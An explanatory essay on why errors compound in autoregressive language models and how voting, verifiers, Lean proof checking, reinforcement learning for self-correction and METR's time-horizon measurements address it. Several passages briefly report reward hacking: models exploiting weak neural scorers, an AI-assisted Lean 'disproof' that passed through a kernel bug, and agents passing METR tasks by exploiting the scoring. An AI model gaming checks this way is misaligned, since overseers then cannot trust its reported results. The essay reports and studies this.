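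Their remedy, also called LEAD, gives the model slightly more context when a step looks difficult. The system first collects several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model write series of eight moves, some starting from the current board and others from the previous one. It discards any series that contradicts an accepted move, then chooses the disputed move by a vote across the remaining series.

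The different starting points matter because some moves can be hard only when the model starts with them. On its hardest move at *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles at *n* = 13. It solved 28% without the moves beyond the disputed one, and none with only one starting point.

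LEAD doesn't remove the danger of shared errors. At *n* = 17, GPT-5.2's first predictions were often all the same wrong board, so the system would have accepted it without further checking. The researchers had to increase the number of first predictions from 17 to 70 to expose disagreement. The system then solved 80% of the puzzles, using an average of 43.5 million tokens each, compared with about 2 million for ordinary voting.

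Some solutions may take less computation. The hard moves mostly differed between models, so a vote among several models could help. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the checkers, since the models had much less trouble copying the numbered disks in the Tower of Hanoi. A program that counted the checkers would catch a missing one immediately, much as Meyerson and colleagues' software caught missing disks.

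### A calculation with only some steps protected

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, show what happens when voting covers only part of the work. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b calculate an MD5 hash, a fingerprint that computers use to identify files. The calculation mixes four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds, and any mistake changes the result completely. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order, each for one small operation, and carry the four numbers from one call to the next.

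In the first version, the tools were ordinary programs that never made mistakes. With the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct. If the error rate were constant, as LeCun assumes, that result would imply about one error in 400 calls. Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers had abandoned a trial run.

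In the second version, a copy of the same model replaced each tool and did the arithmetic. It tried each operation three times, and the majority answer went back to the first model, called the driver. The copies sometimes subtracted the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum was too large, but voting removed almost all of these errors. Voting couldn't correct the driver's own mistakes, because there was only one driver. Even when the researchers corrected every arithmetic error, a run failed if the driver had put one of the four numbers in the wrong place. Pai and Xian don't report how often the second version produced the right fingerprint.

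Some of the driver's mistakes were also systematic. In each of seven long runs, it jumped from round 39 to round 48. A vote among several drivers might not eliminate such an error. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, an ordinary program kept track of the position and decided when to ask for the next move, so the model could not skip ahead.

Keeping the model's input short isn't always best. When the hosting software deleted the driver's earlier reasoning, runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls. The voting systems didn't need a record of earlier reasoning because each call's input already included all the necessary information.

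### Resampling against a checker

A verifier helps more than voting does, because the right answer no longer has to be the most common one and the model only has to produce it at some point. With a perfect verifier, a model whose attempts are each right with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. A model that is right 10% of the time needs an average of ten attempts per step, even if all its wrong attempts agree and would win a vote.

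Checking small steps still helps. If *p* is 0.99 and the checker examines each step, a 1,000-step task takes about 1,010 attempts at individual steps. If the checker can only judge the finished work, the model needs about 23,000 attempts at the whole task, or 23 million steps.

Most checkers let some mistakes through. Suppose one accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong answer with probability *f*. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts, the probability that the accepted answer is right is

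*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. More patience makes it more likely that the model will get some answer accepted, without making the accepted answer more trustworthy. The harder the task is for the model, the less an acceptance means. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, the results are as follows:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
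|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Even the error rate in the first row is too high for very long tasks. About one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong, so a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time and one of a million steps almost never does. A second checker lowers *f* only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. For instance, two sets of tests for a program offer little more protection than one if neither tries an empty file.

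### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer usually does the checking. Lean, one of the programs made for this, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

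According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean code for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blog's author tried to check it on an ordinary computer, which ran out of memory, and succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that all 13 million lines were free of them would be about 0.0002%. But the code didn't have to be right the first time, because a model can rewrite the parts that are rejected and keep the rest. The finished proof therefore shows what a model can do with a checker, but we can't tell from it how many attempts failed.

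Lean itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. An outdated version of an independent checker also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

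In the limiting case of the table above, no valid proof exists, so *p* is zero and anything the checker accepts exposes a fault in it. Strong models are more likely to expose such faults because they can search for anything that gets accepted. Lean's developers responded by adding redundancy. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that users can run on the same proof. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. A translation of that kernel into another programming language guards against bugs in Lean's own compiler. As with voting, the protection depends on the kernels not sharing faults.

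Even a perfect kernel would check only the statement it receives. The Xena post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem stated for all natural numbers, which is false in Lean because its natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that statement, which would soon reveal the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because a model can prove it and the result looks like a success. Reading the statement may not reveal the problem. In one formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

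Sometimes the checked theorem isn't the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. For around 38 of those papers, the code didn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Checking still made a difference, since three papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

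A formal proof can establish a theorem without confirming the steps of the written proof, because a model that translates the written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof.

Computers and people shared the work of checking OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof establishes that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) puts the written version at 1,147 pages. A committee of five experts reviewed the formal version. In early November, Douglas, Gross and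 colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

Douglas and colleagues finished by November 25. They concluded that a computer could determine whether the proof was valid, but that it was harder to determine whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

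## Training models to reason and to correct themselves

Voting and checking leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to make fewer mistakes and to correct the ones it does make, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete response, a program scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. During training, the model therefore has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If the score depends only on the final answer, a response that goes wrong and recovers gets the same score as one that was right throughout.

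Training models to reason and to correct themselves could answer the error-compounding objection without changing how they generate text. The idea is about as old as the term "exposure bias", but its early versions achieved little.

### Early attempts to train on a model's own output

Scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces the correct previous word with the model's own guess, was a step in this direction. Bengio and colleagues tried it on image captions and speech recognition. In the speech experiment, the network labelled each short slice of a recording with a speech sound and received its previous label as input. The two error columns come from different sets of recordings.

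| Previous labels the network received in training | Errors when given correct previous labels | Errors when using its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| 90% correct at first, falling to 50% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| 25% correct at first, falling to 0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always its own | 34.6% | 35.8% |

Neighbouring slices of sound usually have the same label. Bengio and colleagues suspect that the network trained by teacher forcing relied on the previous labels and made too little use of the sound, much as models rely on the Clever Hans cheat in path-star graphs. The network trained only on its own labels learned to use the sound and largely ignore its earlier output.

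Ignoring earlier output works when the recording contains the whole answer, but it would ruin an essay. Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling pushes models towards ignoring earlier output. Suppose half the training texts read "New York" and half read "Los Angeles". When the model's own guess replaces the first word, the target for the second word still comes from the original text. After a guess of "New", the target is therefore "York" half the time and "Angeles" the other half. If half of the first words are replaced, the best possible model under this training gives "York" only a 75% chance after "New", and more data wouldn't help. Huszár speculates that the captioning results were good partly because training stopped before the model had fully adapted to this objective.

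Ranzato and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring whole sentences. Their network wrote a sentence, a program scored its word overlap with a human-written one, and training made every word in the sentence more likely if the score was better than expected. Training didn't push the model to write "walk" twice, because no position had a fixed target word.

An untrained network never learned anything from the reward alone, because random strings from a vocabulary of about 10,000 words almost never get a useful score. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with teacher forcing, then used the reward for only the last two or three words of each sentence, and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. Compared with teacher forcing alone, this raised overlap scores from 13.0 to 16.2 for headlines, from 17.7 to 20.7 for translations and from 27.8 to 29.2 for image captions. Scheduled sampling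 scored 12.2, 20.1 and 28.2 on the same tasks.

Later work raised doubts about how much the reward contributed to such gains. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a translation model in a similar way, and its overlap score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72. Both versions probably increased the probability of words the model already ranked highest, which can raise the score by itself.

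The model also rarely sampled the words it most needed to learn. When its first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. In simulations, a correct word that started second could reach first within 100,000 training steps, but one that started below fourth hardly gained probability even after a million. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) likewise reports that reinforcement learning rarely improved on strong translation models, and that human raters saw no benefit when one system's overlap scores rose.

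These tasks also gave a model little chance to recover from mistakes. A caption or translation contains only the answer, so a model can't write a wrong word and then correct it. The reward was based on similarity to a reference sentence, which is a poor measure of correctness.

### Rewards for correct answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek removed both limitations in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It prompted a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to write out its reasoning before answering questions in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known one and ran tests on each piece of code. The model earned a reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Nothing scored the reasoning itself, and the model received no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage.

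The model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses to each question. Training then compared them with one another by calculating an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward of this response − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens of a response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all follow the format, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

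R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew steadily longer, although nothing rewarded length. They also came to include more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point the use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

Accuracy and response length rose together. If every token carried the same fixed risk of ruining the answer, these longer responses should have been less accurate. Many of the extra tokens must have repaired mistakes or broken the problem into easier steps.

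The final scores don't show how much each of these contributed. The method gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a correct response contains a wrong turn, training reinforces both the wrong turn and the correction. Wrong turns should still become rarer over many responses, since they occur more often in failed ones. But researchers have to look at what a model does after making a mistake to find out whether it has learned to repair its mistakes.

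### Asking a model to review its answer

Before models were trained to reason, many researchers hoped that a model could correct itself if simply asked to. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* with three prompts. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its input. It received no outside information about whether its answers were right.

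| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions. But the direction of change was consistent, and other wordings of the review prompt didn't produce a gain either.

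Earlier studies had reported large improvements because their software compared each answer with the known solution and stopped the review as soon as the two matched, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score in mathematics rose to 97.5%. Debate between several copies of a model, without access to the solution, did worse than a simple vote over independent responses. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on the mathematics test and voting scored 88.2%.

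Reviewing its own answers makes a model more accurate only if it corrects more wrong answers than it changes from right to wrong. This is harder for an accurate model because it has more right answers to lose. GPT-4 got 4.5% of the mathematics questions wrong. Even if it had corrected half of those, its overall accuracy would have fallen if it had also changed more than 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct.

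### Training the second attempt

A year later, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash directly in this skill. The model attempted a mathematics problem, always received the same message that there might be an error, whether or not its first attempt was right, and tried again. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

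| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The researchers trained the model by imitation, pairing wrong answers from the original model with correct ones and teaching it to produce the correct answer from the wrong one. It got better at correcting the stored mistakes but worse at correcting its own, which changed during training. The same gap appeared in a programming experiment, where imitation raised the success rate at fixing another model's faulty programs from 47% to 60%, but the trained model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs. This is clear evidence of exposure bias, because the model learned to correct one set of mistakes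 and failed on the different set it met in use.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts didn't teach correction either. A model can earn a high reward by making its first attempt as good as possible and then repeating it, and that is what the model learned to do. The researchers' method, SCoRe, prevents this in two stages. It first rewards only the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so the model has mistakes to practise on. It then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

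bonus = α × (reward of second attempt − reward of first attempt)

If α is 2, for example, the model gains an extra 2 points for correcting a wrong answer and loses 2 for making a right answer wrong.

Most of the benefit in mathematics came from leaving correct answers alone. The model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts before training, but rose by 4.4 points after training. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer correct answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The trained model still repaired only 14.5% of its wrong first attempts. Repairs mattered more on programming problems. Training raised the share of problems that the model fixed on its second attempt from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

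Correction also improved accuracy within a fixed computing budget. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent solutions added 7.4 points, while using half the budget for corrections before the vote added 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction, so the results don't show whether further rounds would help.

### How often reasoning-trained models repair their errors

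Reasoning-trained models can notice mistakes without being prompted to, but this ability doesn't come entirely from reasoning training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in chains of thought and found that a range of open models corrected them, including some with no training in long reasoning. They suggest that reasoning training strengthens a tendency models already have.

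Models seem to repair their own errors less often. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning-trained models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every place where a chain reached a possible answer, then checked whether later reasoning changed it. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

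The 2% figure understates how well the models correct themselves, because it is a share of all later passages, including the many that followed a correct answer. If a model's first answer is wrong 30% of the time, a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points would mean a net repair of 5% to 12% of its wrong answers. The figure also leaves out mistakes that a model fixed before reaching its first answer, which may account for most repairs in a long calculation.

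*FoE* ("forest of errors", 2026) also found that reflection removes only a very small share of the errors in a chain of thought. Once a model moved past its first solution, its reflections became rarer, less complete and shallower. When the researchers inserted a hint that something was wrong, models made true corrections more often in the first solution than in later ones, where they often made false corrections or changed nothing. This fits the tests in which earlier mistakes harmed later reasoning.

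When and how software intervenes in a model's reasoning can affect whether the model reaches the right answer. In *Reflective Confidence* (2025), software detected points where a model's confidence in its next tokens fell. When the software made the model go back one sentence and try again, 35% of the interrupted chains ended with the right answer. When it instead prompted the model to reflect on the possible flaw, 66% did. These percentages may overstate the rate of repair, since some of the interrupted chains may have contained no error.

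Models can backtrack without writing out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason in their internal states before choosing among several answers. On 32% of questions, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another. Of these switches, 52% led to the correct answer. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the switches weren't random.

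Models probably find planted errors easier to correct than their own. If a model misunderstands a problem, the same misunderstanding can affect its check, whereas a planted error usually conflicts with what the model would have written. The evidence suggests that training improves accuracy more by preventing mistakes than by repairing finished answers. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, models learned to imitate chains of thought that contained either one candidate answer or six. Training on the six-answer chains raised final accuracy by about 4 points more than training on the one-answer chains, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

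### Writing out the steps before a hard choice

A chain of thought also addresses the lookahead problem. In the path-star graph where the correct path is 12 85 21 64, a model that must answer immediately has to find 85 without writing anything down. If it can reason first, it can write the path backwards from 64, as in reversed training, and then copy it in the right order, so 85 is no longer hard to predict. The model could also follow each branch outward from 12, returning to 12 whenever it reaches the wrong end.

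*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even a linear next-token predictor, which is far simpler than a Transformer, can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that it trains on suitable chains of thought. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a function requires its "length complexity". A simple predictor may need a longer chain than a more powerful one would for the same function.

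The parity problem shows why intermediate steps help. To decide whether 10110 contains an odd or even number of 1s, a model can write the running result after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Each word depends only on the previous word and one new digit. Teacher forcing helps here because the model receives the correct third word when it learns to write the fourth, so it can learn that step even if it still gets earlier ones wrong. Unlike in path-star training, the model is trained to write the intermediate steps.

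In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that intermediate steps can make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable. The task must break down into simple sub-tasks whose number grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and each sub-task may depend on only a fixed number of earlier results. Running parity meets these conditions, with one sub-task per digit.

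*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of training examples needed can be independent of the chain's length if the model applies the same rule at every step. The theorem by Foster and colleagues depends on a similar condition, that the model uses the same parameters at every step.

All of this assumes that useful steps are available to learn from. *Position* (2025) describes Malach's theorem as showing that suitable training data exists for every efficiently computable function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone has this data, and published proofs and programs usually leave out the failed attempts and the reasoning that led to the final version. It also doesn't provide a practical method for problems with no known efficient solution, such as factoring very large numbers.

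### Whether rewards can discover the steps

Reinforcement learning can supply missing steps if the model already produces them sometimes. R1-Zero's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before training, so there were correct answers to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests what happens when the model produces no correct answers.

They gave a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, path-star graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, counting the centre. The model could write a chain of thought. It earned a reward only for the complete correct path, which it never found. If it could have followed a branch reliably, guessing which branch to take would have succeeded about one time in ten, so it evidently had trouble with more than the choice of branch. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed nothing, because every response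 earned the same reward of zero.

Three more elaborate methods failed too. One judges each reasoning step by having the model finish the response several times from before the step and from after it. When every attempt fails, the comparison shows no difference between steps. Another uses a different model to finish the responses. Helper models that could solve 65% or 85% of the graphs did distinguish some steps from others, but the trained model's output degenerated into repeated characters. The third encourages varied attempts in the hope that one succeeds. All of these methods did work on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training.

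What solved the hard graphs was adding easier ones to the training data, with no change to the reinforcement learning. The easier graphs had to be of the right kind:

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| Two branches of five nodes | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | No |
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes |
| All three kinds | Yes |

When the easier training graphs had only two branches, the model often tried two branches of a hard graph and then committed to an answer. When they had only two nodes per branch, a single lookup was enough, so the model never learned to go back. In graphs with five branches of five nodes, it had to follow a branch and return from it. A model trained on those alone solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Developers don't have to know in advance which easy problems will help, since mixing all of them worked as well.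 Shorter paths had also helped in Frydenlund's experiments with next-token training.

A larger training run can find rarer successes. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses in training. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, that many attempts at similar problems would produce about five successes. But the chance shrinks exponentially with the number of unfamiliar steps, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's picture of training as a search. More computing power therefore helps much less than a series of problems that introduces the steps gradually.

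Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one kind of puzzle, and they deliberately excluded examples of good reasoning, which developers can normally provide. Their results show that a model trained with rewards alone may fail to discover a method. They don't show how often this happens with the largest models, whose pretraining makes many more of the useful steps likely.

### Whether the objections are answered or conceded

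These results can be taken to show either that developers have answered the objections while keeping generation autoregressive, or that they have conceded them, because training on existing text wasn't enough and they had to add something else.

For LeCun's objection, the first reading is more convincing. LeCun called for a different way of generating text, but reasoning-trained models still write one token at a time with an error rate above zero. Rewards for correct results teach them to work around their errors. A model that writes out one branch, rejects it as wrong and tries another is also searching in its text, contrary to LeCun's claim that a pure language model does no search. LeCun can still object that this is inefficient, but that is a weaker claim than that the method is doomed.

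Bachmann and Nagarajan criticised a training method, so adding a different one concedes part of their case. R1-Zero's large improvement shows that pretraining had left the model far short of what it could do. That pretraining wasn't purely next-token prediction, since its base model, DeepSeek-V3, also learned to predict several tokens at once.

However, teacher forcing may be less to blame than the training text. DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models, which then reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the same models. Kang and colleagues also improved two models by having them imitate other models' chains of thought. Next-token training can teach intermediate steps once they are in the text, and reinforcement learning was one way to produce such text.

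Self-correction is stronger evidence for the second reading. Kumar and colleagues found that imitating examples of corrections didn't reliably teach a model to correct its own mistakes. The model had to practise on mistakes it was currently making. Exposure bias is therefore a real limitation of training on a fixed set of texts, even if it doesn't make autoregressive generation unworkable.

How far reinforcement learning can make up for this depends on the reward. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks because a model can learn to exploit their weaknesses and get high scores for bad answers. It used such networks to judge helpfulness and safety on general requests, which have no answer key. But it included the helpfulness and other preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's 1,700-step final training stage, because it found that using them for longer could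 lead to the same problem.

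## How success falls with length on real tasks

A researcher can count the steps in a running sum or a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but not in most paid work. One programmer may fix a bug with three commands and another with thirty, and agents vary just as much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses this measure to define a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. This resembles horizon length but is measured in human working time instead of steps.

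### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where no reliable times exist, an expert estimates the length. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

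The agent then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR also looks for agents that passed by exploiting the scoring. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. In a March analysis, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

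The best model in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These figures imply that β was about 1, so the curve predicts 33% success on tasks of about two hours and 9% on tasks of about ten hours.

Kwa and colleagues also found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months (212 days) since 2019. The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

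### Horizons in 2026

Growth has been faster since then. In a January note, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

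By then METR was running out of long tasks, and it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results from new tests that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

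The trend is better established than any single number in it. METR's collection grew to 228 tasks in January, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long (METR, 2026). The measured times are also noisy. The March analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

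The choice of curve also matters. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Removing the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

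*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the human times were off by as much as two people typically differ, a model's horizon could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test the effect of METR's strongest professionals tending to do the hardest tasks, which, if it happened, could make the doubling time wrong as well.

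Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty relates to human time, using results from 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. A 30-minute task presumably contains many more steps than a 2-minute one, so if every step carried the same risk of error, success should have fallen noticeably over that range.

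METR warns that a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for 12 hours, because agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems also doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do the problems in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Early mistakes should do the most damage on tasks like this.

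### A constant chance of failing

Many different curves fall as tasks get longer, and their shapes have different implications for error compounding. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed the simplest one. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate, so that its chance of failing in the next minute of human working time is the same however far it has got. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

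P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The time horizon works like a radioactive half-life.

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the half-life of 59 minutes corresponds to a 1.2% chance of failure per minute. The formula has only one adjustable number, so it also predicts the 80% horizon, which Ord could check. That horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise. Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers.

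Ord saw this as indirect evidence about how agents fail. One would expect a constant hazard rate if long tasks consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed, and agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. A constant hazard rate would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same rate, since halving the hazard rate doubles the length of task an agent can do at every level of reliability.

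People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% on tasks of 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, but also noted that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same result.

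### A hazard rate that declines

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for risks that change over time. Written in terms of the time horizon, it is

P(success) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, as it does for a machine that wears out. If *k* is below 1, it falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

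Hamilton's estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it, but the estimates for all the models were unlikely to fall clearly on the same side of 1 by chance.

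The table shows what the formula predicts for an agent or person with a given 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

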